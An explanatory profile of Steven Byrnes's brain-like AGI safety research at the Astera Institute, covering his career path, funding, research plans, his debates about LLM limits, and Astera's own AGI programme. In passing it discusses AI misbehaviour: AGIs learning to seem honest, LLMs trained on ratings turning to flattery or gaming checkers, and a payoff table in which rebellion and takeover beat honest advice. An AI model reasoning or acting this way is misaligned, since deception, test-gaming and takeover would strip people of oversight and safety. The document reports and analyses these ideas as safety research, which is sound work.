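# Steven Byrnes's alignment research at the Astera Institute as a career model

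## How did Steven Byrnes come to do alignment research at Astera?

Steven Byrnes is a physicist in the Boston area who works full-time on how to make one kind of future AI safe. The Astera Institute, a private science foundation in California started by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has funded that work since August 2022. Astera also runs its own large programme to build brain-inspired general AI.

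Byrnes's position at Astera interests people choosing a career because it differs from the options they mostly hear about in AI safety: jobs at AI companies, doctoral programmes and short personal grants. He has a lasting post at a nonprofit, where he pursues a research agenda he had written down before he arrived. He has no degree in neuroscience or computer science, and he entered the field by writing blog posts in his spare time. The order of events matters to anyone thinking of copying him, because it helps show how much of his path others could follow and how much was luck.

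Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes uses the term more strictly than most people, for systems that could invent new science and technology, or found and run companies, without human direction. He does not count today's large language models (LLMs), the systems behind current chatbots and agents, which developers first train to predict text. Alignment is the technical problem of giving an AI motives that people would want it to have. Most of Byrnes's work is about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI that uses learning principles similar to those of the human brain. He does not recommend building it, but he thinks somebody probably will, and he wants a workable safety plan to exist by then.

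### Draper, and a new hobby

Byrnes worked as a physicist before 2019. His website lists a Harvard degree in physics and mathematics, a Berkeley doctorate on solar cells, laser physics and physical chemistry, and three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard in thermodynamics and optics. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at Draper, a nonprofit research and development laboratory in the Boston area. His projects there covered atomic clocks, telescopes, satellites, navigation algorithms and lidar, the laser ranging that some self-driving cars use. He also picked up a little machine learning and did some work on brain-computer interfaces.

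Byrnes already knew the argument that advanced AI might be dangerous. He told Liron Shapira in a 2025 podcast interview, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, that he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in about 2016 and decided that this was a problem for AI people, and he wasn't one of them.

Byrnes came to AGI safety through his habit of taking up a demanding subject for several years in his free time. He wrote large parts of Wikipedia's physics coverage, then spent four years checking whether cold fusion might be real, writing 29 blog posts and concluding that it is not. When he finished, he picked AGI safety, by his own count the fifth such hobby of his life. His ambitions were small. He thought he could at least comment on other people's posts and write some explanatory material. He worked as he had before, reading his way into an unfamiliar literature, writing up what he found,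 and arguing about it patiently with strangers on the internet, and funders later paid him to do much the same thing.

Byrnes came to neuroscience through a podcast he heard in 2019. In it, Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur with a theory of the brain, argued that the whole neocortex runs more or less one learning algorithm. Hawkins said he was well on the way to understanding the algorithm and would build AGI from it. Byrnes came to think Hawkins was right about the single algorithm but wrong about how close he was to understanding it. Byrnes also noticed that nobody in AI safety seemed to be asking what would follow if Hawkins were right. He knew essentially no neuroscience at the time, so he started to teach himself.

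In *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* (2022), Byrnes describes reading and writing about alignment in the gaps between a full-time job and two young children, and looking almost at once for a way to get paid for it. The standard advice was to apply for an existing safety job or go back to graduate school. Neither appealed to him, because he had high living expenses and did not want to leave Boston. He also thought of a handful of projects at Draper that seemed at least slightly relevant, such as talking his way onto his colleagues' project on uncertainty in machine learning, which was funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He dropped those ideas too. Looking back, he is glad, because he believes he achieved far more by blogging in his scraps of free time than he would have in an institution at that stage. Nobody can check that, but the dates do show that he wrote publicly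 for about two years before he was paid for it.

### The 2021 grant

In March 2021, Byrnes received a grant to work on AGI safety full-time for a year. He announced on LessWrong, the discussion site where he had been posting, that a sponsor had given it to him "out of the blue". He thanked Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and the donor lottery of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA is a central organisation of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

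In a donor lottery, people put donations into a pot, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all the money goes. Each person's odds are proportional to their contribution. Someone who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 lottery has a 1% chance of directing the full $100,000, and the winner has good reason to think much harder about the choice than a $1,000 donor would.

Barnes had won the larger of two lotteries in the 2019–20 round, and with it $500,000 to direct. Deere (2019) set out the rules in *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* and later posted the result there, on 3 February 2020. Formally, winners only recommended grants, and CEA made the final decision. CEA warned that it would probably be somewhat averse to risky grants, so it let winners in the US and Britain use a separate charitable account instead.

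The design suits a case like Byrnes's unusually well. In *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season*, Deere and Vollmer (2020) point out that a person with $1,000 can realistically do little more than give to an established charity, whereas a person with $100,000 can pay for novel research. Barnes did pay for such research. By November 2020 she had directed about $40,000 to a French effective altruism group to employ another independent researcher, Adam Shimi, for a year of AI safety work. Byrnes did not say in his announcement how much he received. Shimi's grant gives a rough idea, though Byrnes presumably needed more for a year in Boston because his living costs were high.

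Byrnes got his funding partly through luck. A lottery put half a million dollars under the control of one person who knew the field and was willing to back individuals. With a different winner, the money might have gone to farmed animal welfare or pandemic response, as much of an earlier winner's did. But Byrnes was also easy to find. He had two years of posts that any funder could read, and he offered to send his written research proposal to anyone who asked. One reader replied to the announcement that he had occasionally plotted ways to help people, Byrnes in particular, do this work full-time.

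Timing also helped. Byrnes recalls that in 2019 and 2020 people began calling him an effective altruist and inviting him to effective altruism events purely because he had started blogging about AGI safety, which he says was far less common then. Two years of equally good posts would probably attract less notice today.

### A book-length series on grant money

Byrnes planned to spend the grant year learning how the brain works as an algorithm and applying the results to AGI safety. Late in 2021, while drafting a technical post, he realised that it relied on many beliefs and terms of his own that no reader would share. He began a background section, which grew into *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of 15 posts that assumes no background knowledge and ends with a list of open problems. The series took nearly all his working time until May 2022, when he published the last part.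 In 2025, he and a helper made a 225-page PDF of the series for people who wanted a version they could cite or print.

In the series' acknowledgements, Byrnes thanks Barnes and the donor lottery for financial support "when I first wrote and published this", and McCaleb and Astera, where he now works, for support during later revisions. The most thorough revision, a new version of the whole series, came out in January 2026.

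The one-year grant from March 2021 should have run out around March 2022, two months before Byrnes finished the series and five months before Astera took over. Yet in the same acknowledgements, he credits only the lottery money for the writing. In the 2024 edition of his yearly review, *My AGI safety research*, he likewise thanks Barnes and the lottery for grant funding "in 2021-2022". The lottery money therefore probably supported him through the gap. Barnes may have extended the grant, or Byrnes may have made the first sum last, but he doesn't say which.

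This order of events matters for anyone who treats the case as a model. By the summer of 2022, before Astera took him on, Byrnes had published a complete, book-length statement of his views and research plans that McCaleb could read. Barnes had taken a bigger risk a year and a half earlier by backing a physicist with a blog and a plan to learn neuroscience.

### The offer from Astera

At the end of 2022, Byrnes wrote that he had switched jobs "when Jed McCaleb generously offered me a home at Astera Institute". That wording describes an invitation from the founder. Byrnes mentions no advertised vacancy, application or competition, and he does not explain how McCaleb came across his work, so readers who hope to follow him cannot learn from his account how to seek a similar position.

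There are also few such openings. In the 2026 revision of the series, Byrnes cites a tally that puts worldwide funding for AGI safety at about $150 million a year, including safety teams at AI companies, with data through 2024. He guesses that well under 1% of that goes to technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs, the category that includes his own work. If he is right, everyone in that category shares less than $1.5 million a year. Byrnes is more optimistic. He concludes that the subfield is small but not saturated, and that people with good ideas have a decent chance of finding funders.

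Little is known about the position. Byrnes gives his title on LessWrong as "Research Fellow at Astera", and his profile still listed it in September 2026, above a post from 29 August. He lives in Boston and works remotely for the foundation, which is on the other side of the country, so he could take the job without moving. His wish not to move had ruled out other jobs in 2019. He has called Astera his employer and the position a job, which suggests something more secure than a renewable grant. But in the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research* he thanks McCaleb and Astera for "generously supporting my research", as a grantee would.

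Byrnes told Shapira that he hates hands-on work, management and mentorship, is bad at all three, and doesn't have to do any of them. In the series, he tells readers who would like to work with him that he is not currently interested in hiring or supervising anyone, though he is happy to collaborate and correspond. He does have a coworker, Seth Herd, whom he credits for comments on drafts. This arrangement is unusual for a senior researcher, since a professor with the same output would normally supervise students and a team lead at a company would have staff.

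*Steve Byrnes*, Astera's two-sentence profile page for him, does not give his salary, length of appointment, duties or the procedure for reviewing his work, which are the terms a person weighing a similar offer would ask about first. Byrnes's yearly reviews and website do not give them either. His closest remark about pay, in the series, is about the field in general and gives no figure for Astera. He writes that people in philanthropically funded AGI safety work should not hope to match private-sector salaries, let alone stock options at an AI company, but that funders understand that better pay attracts better people and that some researchers, himself included, have mortgages and childcare to pay for.

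The more serious gap is the length of the appointment. Four years of unbroken support is long for independent alignment research, and it is some evidence that McCaleb means to continue. But the support could rest on either an open-ended contract or an informal understanding that McCaleb could end next spring.

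## What has the position let him work on, and who checks it?

Byrnes bases his research on a theory that divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas. It starts out more or less blank and learns from experience. The smaller part, the Steering Subsystem, is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, and it supplies innate drives, such as the drives to eat when hungry and avoid pain.

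Byrnes thinks the brain does a kind of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns to act so as to get more reward. The innate drives act as the reward function, which determines how much reward the system gets and so shapes what it comes to want. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, praises this theory as a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature, so the theory has received some attention beyond the forums where he publishes.

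Social drives are especially hard to explain because everything a person knows is stored in the learned part of the brain as, roughly, an enormous table of unlabelled patterns. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, you react at once, and you would react differently if Jun had named Fang. Genes cannot have wired in anything about Xiu, so some mechanism must connect the right learned pattern to the right innate reaction. Byrnes has been trying to work out that mechanism since 2019.

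Byrnes thinks this research matters for AI because he expects the developers of a brain-like AGI to one day have a slot in their source code labelled "reward function". While the system is weak, they will fill the slot with something obvious and see whether the results are impressive. If the AI misbehaves, they will switch it off and try again. At some level of ability, this trial and error stops being safe because a failure could be a catastrophe. If the developers notice in time, they may look for published work on what to put in the slot, and Byrnes wants that work to exist. His argument depends on many conditions, and he says that plenty of unrelated things could also go wrong.

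At the end of 2022, Byrnes described the science he was after as a formula in which innate drives X plus life experience Y produce an adult AGI that is trying to do Z. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) gives the example of Bob. X is a drive that makes Bob feel good when people he admires think well of him. Y is a set of friends who think wine connoisseurs are wonderful. The result, Z, is that Bob becomes a connoisseur and takes pride in it, even when nobody is watching. If Bob had the same X but grew up around older kids who love Disney princess films, he might end up proud of his encyclopedic knowledge of Disney princesses.

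A developer needs to work backwards from a Z that people could live with to an X and a Y that lead to it, and nobody knows how. Byrnes's modest argument for studying human drives is that humans at least provide real cases to learn from. His bolder argument is that developers might leave out bloodlust and teenage angst but copy some of the other drives.

### Where the time went

In the second half of 2022, his first months at Astera, Byrnes spent about 45% of his substantive working time on this neuroscience problem. Another 45% went to other research, which included emails, forum comments and anything else he felt a need to say, and 10% went to outreach. Most of his work on the main project was reading about the hypothalamus and neighbouring brain regions. At the end of the year, he said he still didn't know how social instincts work.

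He skipped the next yearly review. The 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* describes what he hopes is a breakthrough. For years he had suspected that social instincts depend on brief simulations of what another person is feeling, but he couldn't work out a single example. In late 2023 he guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He then got stuck on how social status works, resolved that in early 2024, and spent the rest of the year following leads in the neuroscience. Many were mostly dead ends, though one turned into an eight-part series on how people picture their own minds. He ended up with a sketch of one brain circuit that would explain compassion, spite and the wish for approval.

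Byrnes gives an example of the approval part in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. You and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. If she seems to feel good, you feel good, and if she seems to feel bad, you feel bad, so you come to want her to like you and what you are doing. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward. He uses Sympathy Reward for the more general case, where a friend's happiness is pleasant to you whether or not it has anything to do with you.

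That work was all neuroscience, and it took more than two years from the day he joined Astera. In 2025 he turned to the alignment problem itself and found it much less fun. He compared 2024 to zipping down a street and 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. Part of the reason, he writes in the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, is that a question about the brain certainly has an answer, and many existing experiments bear on it. He has neither advantage when he works on aligning a machine that doesn't exist yet. To keep his spirits up, he kept a list of what he had learned in the past year.

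He also strayed from his main research. He spent a week in January 2025 on the genetics of heritability, which he says has been useful repeatedly since, and he argued at length on Twitter with two researchers about the economics of superintelligence without changing either's mind. Both reviews end by inviting anyone who thinks he should spend his time differently to make the case, and they mention no other request that he justify his plans.

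### Two plans, neither of them good

Byrnes has had two general ideas for a solution since at least 2022. One is for developers to shape an AGI's desires directly, for example by giving it a desire to obey people, follow the law, or invent a better solar cell. His main worry is that as the AGI keeps learning, it will form new concepts and discover options that nobody had thought of when the developers gave it the desire, and the desire may then no longer mean what they intended. He is also uneasy that no creature has ever had a motivation system like this.

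The other idea is to build something like human social drives into the reward function. This is appealing because a few humans do turn out wise and kind, which shows that such drives can work at least sometimes. But perhaps they only produce decent behaviour in somebody who thinks at human speed, lives among other people and can't overpower them all, and an AGI would meet none of those conditions for long.

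In December 2025 he concluded that both plans have severe problems, which might or might not be solvable. He had realised during the year that the plans are two ends of one spectrum, but this didn't help, because he thought the whole spectrum was bad.

The July 2026 notes came from four more months of work on the second plan, and by then he was much more pessimistic about the first. He assumes that somebody already has a brain-like AGI in the lab, that others are at most a year or two behind, and that attempts to pause have failed. He then considers what should go in the slot. Sympathy Reward alone would be a disaster, since an AGI that only wants people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. He hopes Approval Reward would counteract this, because in humans it grows into pride in being honest, helpful or respectful of what others want.

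Byrnes considers whether that pride would survive once the AGI could get away with anything. He writes a dialogue between an imagined pessimist and optimist, with his own honesty as the test case. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught. He concludes that this worry comes mostly from pride rather than fear of punishment, because he feels it even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and he hardly minds annoying people in public when he is sure he's right. Fear of punishment would vanish in an AGI that nobody could catch, but he thinks such pride can hold up under extreme differences in power if it forms in the right way, and only then.

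He suspects the right way is indirect. If developers reward an AGI just for one person's approval, it will probably learn to seem honest, which is easier to learn than honesty. He would rather give it an innate dislike of confusion. People who love understanding things tend to admire those who explain them well, and come to take pride in doing the same. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". Its job would be to work out what to do about superintelligence and tell people, whether or not they want to hear it.

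This is his favourite plan, but he writes that he hates it and expects it to fail. The evidence for its central step is largely introspection by Byrnes, who is unusually scrupulous and admits he may like the idea because the AGI would resemble him. His proposed next step is more solid. He suggests going through the large literature on personality to see how differences in innate drives could produce truth-seekers rather than flatterers.

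### The bet against LLMs

This work is worth much more if LLMs don't reach AGI first. In December 2025, Byrnes guessed that they would plateau before then. He added, "But any day now, right?", repeating a joke he had made a year earlier.

LLMs kept improving in 2026. By the end of the year, LLM-based agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In his July notes, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem a company might safely give a future brain-like AGI to solve, and by the end of November a proof had been found with AI.

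That doesn't refute him. A system can prove theorems without being able to found and run a company unaided, and he had already set his bar for AGI that high in a 2024 FAQ, *Artificial General Intelligence*. It is harder to say what would refute him. In July 2026 he told a commenter that he found it tricky to derive predictions about future LLMs from the limit he believes in. He was confident they could not wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but that prediction won't be settled soon.

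He has at least explained his reasons in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, from March 2026. Developers train an LLM largely to imitate text, then freeze its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If a similar system watched another AI learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps, it might learn to copy the other AI's play. He argues that it couldn't copy the learning, because the only practical way to find out what a million updates do is to carry them out. People keep learning for decades, which is how they build whole new fields.

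Leading figures at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, were less worried. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Amodei had also floated simply letting models take in more text at once. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which an LLM is trained on a library with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given the linear algebra textbooks. He predicts it will fail at any tricky question that goes beyond the textbooks, because each concept makes sense only in terms of others that are just as new. As of March, nobody had tried the experiment.

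A commenter whom others in the thread call Alex gave the best reply. An LLM can write notes to itself as it works, and RL could teach it to write explanations that suit the way it reads. Byrnes answered that the notes only add to the textbook, which the model reads with the same frozen weights every time. Alex agreed that current models would fail the test but thought later ones might pass. Alex also argued that even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, automating AI research may not take a new field's worth of concepts, because the existing ones leave so much easy work undone. In that case LLMs could help invent their own replacement, and their limits would delay it only a little.

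In July, Byrnes responded to Victor Levoso, another forum commenter, who had argued that RL makes up a growing share of LLM training, so people should be less sure that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation or that older papers on the question still apply. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes grants that RL matters a great deal in practice but argues that models still learn mostly from imitation. In his made-up example, imitation supplies 322 bits of information by raising a model's chance of doing some task to 0.1%. RL then raises the chance to 90%, a factor of 900, which adds about 10 bits. He warns that several of the papers he relies on are out of date, which concedes part of Levoso's point. When a reader objected that some bits count for far more than others, he said he basically agreed.

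He reads the mathematical results the same way. He says mathematicians who already have the background can absorb a new LLM proof quickly, much as they would learn a stranger's name, whereas a student needs years to learn a new field. He was thinking mainly of the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after he wrote this and is a much better test of his view. It would fit his view if experts find that the proof is built from ideas they already had, but would count against it if they need years to learn a new way of thinking from the proof.

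So far, the evidence from 2026 counts against Byrnes's forecast that LLMs will soon plateau, but it doesn't settle his deeper claim about new concepts. He also has an argument for his work that doesn't depend on the forecast. Nobody knows what form AGI will take, so different people should prepare for different kinds, and very few are preparing for the kind he expects. This is a good reason for some people to do this work, but a weaker reason for any particular person to choose it, because the work becomes less likely to matter as LLMs improve.

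### Who checks the work

In August 2026 Byrnes published *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*, a six-minute post that matches four ways of training an LLM to the kind of bad behaviour each typically produces. Training on human ratings, for example, produces flattery, and training against automatic checkers produces a model that will do anything to pass, like a literal-minded genie. He warned that he wasn't an LLM power-user and that LLM alignment wasn't his main expertise. Readers gave the post 382 points, while the July notes on social drives, which are his actual research, have 74 on his list of posts.

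Votes are a poor guide to the quality of Byrnes's posts, as he has said himself, complaining that quick rants often draw far more readers than posts he spent four weeks on. Selection by the forum's editors doesn't mean a post is correct either. The editor who chose *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* for wider attention said the choice meant only that the post was quite plausible, not that it was definitely correct.

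The checking he gets is informal, and some of it is good. His colleague Seth Herd found a critical mistake in an early draft of the 2025 posts on Sympathy and Approval Reward, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote the whole draft. He also has test readers, and he now shows almost every finished draft to LLMs, whose advice he finds usually bad but occasionally useful. After publication, commenters have persuaded him to reword a heading in the July post on imitation and to cut his guess at RL's share of training compute from over 50% to 20%. He logs changes to the 2022 series at the end of each part.

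In one of the more detailed exchanges, under the July notes, a reader proposed making AIs so averse to risk that they would never gamble on a takeover. Byrnes replied with a small payoff table. In it, rebellion gets the AI its ideal outcome half the time and disaster otherwise. Honest advice gets it a merely good outcome if people act on the advice, and disaster if they don't. Rebelling is then the better choice, however cautious the AI is, unless people act on its advice more than half the time. The reader responded with different probabilities. They scrutinized the argument closely, but neither had any data to settle it.

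Specialist review is harder to find. In 2022 Byrnes wrote that he was surely the only person in AGI safety who cared about the role of neuropeptide receptors in the lateral septum, a small region deep in the brain. He was joking about how neglected his problem was, but that neglect also means that the readers who know his alignment arguments best mostly can't check his neuroscience. At the end of 2024 he planned to turn some of his posts into a peer-reviewed paper for a neuroscience journal. In his review of 2025 he mentions no such paper, but he does mention putting the PDF of the 2022 series on a preprint server, which didn't require peer review.

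Byrnes discussed the general problem in a post of 29 August 2026. He argues that when a group's standards are invisible from outside, an outsider can't tell whether its members are real experts or a clique lost in groupthink, unless the group can produce something that anybody could recognise as proof. One of his examples is string theory, the attempt to unify physics that came under public attack in the 2000s. He thinks the string theorists were a real meritocracy and that the rebels who broke their hold on physics departments were wrong. He says he also has superintelligence in mind. Alignment researchers can't show anyone a superintelligence they have made safe, so even a group that was right would look like a clique to many people.

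The best objection came from a commenter who had worked on related mathematics. The commenter argued that string theory lost its appeal because the best physicists in the field were disappointed that it never connected with reality, and that a few hostile blogs had little to do with it. If so, the outsiders had noticed something the insiders also knew. Another reader asked how anyone would find out if the string theory example were false, since disagreement about it seems only to prove the point. Byrnes replied that the examples were meant to explain the idea, as a physics teacher uses an infinite perfect crystal, and that he would change the post if somebody showed they were misleading. He also said he had written it quickly and didn't think it was his best work.

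Byrnes has no real solution beyond explaining the arguments more clearly and hoping that enough people with power will have the time and talent to work through them themselves. Anyone deciding whether to fund him also has to work through the arguments.

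## What does it mean that Astera is also trying to build AGI?

When Byrnes joined Astera in August 2022, it already had a laboratory, Obelisk, trying to build AGI from what scientists know about the brain. Astera (2025) dates Obelisk to the institute's founding in 2020. Byrnes worries about this kind of work, and Astera has put far more money into it since he arrived.

McCaleb founded and funded the institute together with Seemay Chou, a biologist. It is a private operating foundation, so it mainly runs its own projects instead of funding other people's. Astera gave its endowment as $2.5 billion in a 2024 job advert, and its tax filings support that figure. *Astera Institute*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of nonprofits, lists about $1.8 billion in contributions from 2020 to 2022 and none in the next two years. Astera held $2.62 billion at the end of 2024, so it can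 pay a researcher for decades without outside funding.

The filings also give a rough ceiling for Byrnes's pay. Private foundations have to name their five best-paid employees other than officers. For 2024, those five earned between about $206,000 and $447,000. Byrnes isn't among them, so if he was on the payroll, he probably earned less than $206,000. Michael Nielsen, a quantum computing pioneer who is also a research fellow at Astera, earned about $270,000.

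Much of Astera's work has nothing to do with AGI. It has a life sciences division called Radial, a residency for early-stage projects, and a partnership with the US National Science Foundation on automated laboratories. It also campaigns to change how scientists share results, and refuses to spend any time or money on journal publications. At the end of 2024, Byrnes planned to write a paper for a neuroscience journal. If the rule covers him, he would have to do that without Astera's time or money, though he has not said that the rule has hindered him.

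### From Obelisk to a billion-dollar programme

In 2022 Obelisk's chief AGI scientist was Randall O'Reilly, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who builds computer models of how brain areas learn. Astera's *AGI Program*, a 2025 description of the laboratory, lists three questions the team wanted to answer: how an agent keeps learning as its surroundings change, how it works out which of its many actions earned a rare reward, and how planning arises. The team measured its progress on reinforcement learning tasks that people still did much better than AI.

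In December 2025 Astera hired the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, who is known for working out how primate brains represent faces, and promised her programme more than $600 million over a decade. She hypothesises that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as people build sentences from words. Her team will record neural activity on a large scale to look for these units. Then they will try writing patterns into the brain to see whether they can construct or alter what it represents.

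The AGI division followed two months later. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced that George was coming from Google DeepMind to run it, with more than $1 billion committed over the coming decade. He did not say whether that includes Tsao's $600 million. Even if it does, the total is about $100 million a year, nearly as much as Astera spent on everything in 2024. The two teams are meant to draw on each other's work, getting ideas for AI designs from findings about the brain and ideas for experiments from engineering problems.

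George and Jeff Hawkins founded the company Numenta and developed its theory of how the neocortex learns. A podcast interview with Hawkins led Byrnes to start reading neuroscience in 2019. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes says he still works on much the same danger, which is that somebody will reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm or reinvent something similar. Two months later, Astera hired George to attempt something very close to that.

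### What Astera promises about safety

McCaleb took the risks of AI seriously years before he started Astera. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* reported his gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The gift was MIRI's largest single contribution at the time. MIRI's *Top Contributors* now credits him with a total of $773,137, including matching funds.

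Astera's *AI Safety*, the institute's current policy statement, starts from openness. It commits Astera to keep assessing possible harms as its research advances, and to weigh the implications of releasing code or publishing results. It doesn't name a reviewer, a threshold, or a finding that would make Astera stop. The policy is also in tension with the foundation's other commitments. Astera promises that everything it funds is released openly, and McCaleb wrote in the George announcement that progress on AGI gains more from distributed work across the field than from "locking insights away". That approach suits most science, but applying it to a working account of the brain's learning algorithm would give everyone at once the thing Byrnes fears. Astera's review could lead it to withhold the work, but an outsider can't tell which commitment it would put first.

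Astera also defends its programme on safety grounds. Some routes to AGI are probably safer than others, so discovering that a particular brain-like design is unusually risky could steer the whole field away from it. This is reasonable, but such a discovery helps only if other developers believe it. Byrnes thinks he has already made one by argument alone. He expects brain-like AGI to turn out ruthless unless somebody finds a technical breakthrough, and he is trying to find it. Astera does not seem to have said publicly whether it accepts his reasoning.

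Simplex is the largest safety effort that Astera names. The neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers lead the team, which studies the geometric patterns in which a network stores information. They hope to build a theory that covers both brains and machines, and are now scaling their methods to the most advanced AI systems. Astera's safety statement doesn't mention Byrnes. His work and theirs would fit together well enough, since Simplex might let developers see what a trained system is thinking, and Byrnes is trying to work out what reward to train it on.

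Nobody in the AGI division appears to be assigned to that second question. Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists six research problems, including long-range planning, learning from experience, and how the neocortex learns from so little data. One of them concerns rewards, but the problem is how an agent links a reward to the actions that earned it, with the reward itself taken as given. In Byrnes's terms, the programme covers the Learning Subsystem but not the innate drives.

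McCaleb and Astera suggest that brain-based AI would be more "naturally aligned" with human thinking and perception. That may be true in the sense that people might find its concepts easier to recognise, but that is little evidence about its motives. Byrnes's standard counterexample is the high-functioning sociopath, who has an ordinary human learning algorithm and understands other people well, but lacks the usual social instincts (an oversimplification, as he admits). An AGI that copied the cortex and left out those instincts could end up the same way. McCaleb acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to keep an AI's goals aligned as circumstances change. He presents this as a problem with current systems that brain-inspired ones might help to solve, whereas Byrnes expects the brain-like ones to be worse.

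### A good place for him, or a bad one?

Byrnes is formally outside the AGI division. *Sharpening Astera's focus* (McCaleb and Chou, February 2026) separated the foundation from the technical divisions, which now run semi-independently under leaders with the authority of a chief executive. Byrnes is one of three Fellows the foundation supports, along with Nielsen and O'Reilly, so George is not his boss. Astera says it typically backs Fellows for several years and gives them "maximum autonomy". The separation is less complete at the top, because McCaleb, who offered Byrnes the position, is also chief executive of the neuroscience and AGI work.

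The argument for Byrnes being at Astera is that if brain-like AGI arrives, George's team may well be the developers who need a reward function, and he could take his ideas to them directly. McCaleb has known his work since at least 2022. A safety researcher at a university could spend a career trying to get AGI developers to listen.

It's unclear how much people at Astera listen to Byrnes. McCaleb and Chou write that the neuroscience and AGI divisions build on work by "our current researchers and fellows", but they don't say which fellows. They more likely mean O'Reilly, who has spent his career modelling the brain. McCaleb's announcement of the AGI division doesn't mention Byrnes, and working remotely probably makes it harder for him to be heard.

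But a respected critic can also make a project look safer than it is. For example, the explainer *What is Obelisk's research agenda?* describes Obelisk as a laboratory focused on the safety of brain-like AGI as well as its development. It says Obelisk is looking at two routes to alignment, "Controlled AGI" and "Social-instinct AGI", which are Byrnes's names for his own two plans. Neither was on Obelisk's own list of problems in 2025. The explainer isn't Astera's, so it is no evidence that anyone there meant to borrow Byrnes's reputation, but a reader who relied on it would think the people building the AGI were mainly working on making it safe.

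Pressure to keep quiet is harder to judge from outside, but Byrnes still warns publicly about the general danger. A week before McCaleb announced George's appointment, he published a post titled *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. In July he published *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. He wrote that while employed by an institute whose AGI team measured itself on RL tasks, so it would be strange to call him muzzled. Public criticism of Astera's own programme by name would be stronger evidence. Neither he nor Astera seems to have discussed the conflict in public, and we can't infer anyone's motives from that silence.

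Nielsen (2026) went further in *Which Future?*, a talk he gave to Astera staff in January. He took the institute's motto, "The future, faster", and asked which future they had in mind. His chief worry is that superintelligence will discover cheap, simple technologies that could end humanity, and that aligning the AI won't prevent this, because the danger lies in how the world works. He compares alignment to making matches safe. The United States spends more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, on things like better materials and surveillance instead of guardrails for matches. He also said that he had attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and then stopped working on neural networks, because he feared that the long-run effects might be terrible. He hoped that Astera "can contribute in a healthy way". Byrnes commented on the text, and Nielsen was still a Fellow in November. This is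 decent evidence that Fellows can raise awkward questions at Astera, though Nielsen was questioning the direction of the whole field more than George's project, which McCaleb hadn't yet announced.

The conflict also matters most when Byrnes's research does. If LLMs reach AGI first, Astera's programme may turn out to be an expensive piece of neuroscience, and lending it some credibility will have done little harm. But if Byrnes is right that LLMs will stall, his host has one of the better-funded attempts to build the dangerous kind of AGI. His reason for thinking his own research is important is therefore also a reason not to treat Astera's as harmless.

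### What he will and won't publish

Byrnes has a rule for the third worry, that his ideas could speed up the people he wants to slow down. At the end of 2022, a reader asked whether he would publish everything he learned about social instincts. He answered that questions about how the brain's learning algorithm works, such as what model it builds, how it updates that model and how it judges a situation's value, are highly relevant to capabilities, but that the question of what its reward function contains mostly isn't. The example of the clever, competent sociopath is evidence for this too.

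Byrnes expected to be able to publish his main results. But he saw a small chance that parts of his explanation of social instincts could bring AGI closer, in which case he would probably withhold those parts and publish the rest. A reader also feared that somebody might copy a half-understood set of human drives into an AI and produce suffering on an enormous scale. Byrnes replied that future programmers will give their systems some distorted version of human motives whether he helps or not, so he would rather they understood what they were doing. He thought publishing would reduce that risk on balance, but that reasonable people could disagree.

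The distinction is sensible but not always clear. Byrnes named curiosity as an exception, a part of the reward function that probably does make a system more capable. His favourite plan in 2026 starts from an innate dislike of confusion, which is at least closely related to curiosity, so the drive he now thinks most promising for safety probably also makes systems more capable. Researchers have used curiosity as a reward in machine learning for decades, so he probably revealed little new about how to build such systems.

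It is also hard to study the brain's drives without studying how it learns, because drives have to connect with patterns that the cortex has learned. In the same 2022 review, Byrnes reported a lot of progress on his big-picture understanding of how RL works in the brain, a subject he had called capability-relevant.

Byrnes's work could also speed up AGI development. A good reward function might not make an AGI any smarter, but it could remove a developer's main reason for holding back. Nielsen has a similar complaint about technical alignment in general, which he thinks mostly helps companies sell their systems and so accelerates the race. Byrnes has no product to improve, but he has colleagues with a billion dollars who would presumably welcome a solution to alignment, and a rule about publication doesn't cover what he tells them in conversation. It is also unclear how withholding a result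 would fit with Astera's promise to release everything it funds.

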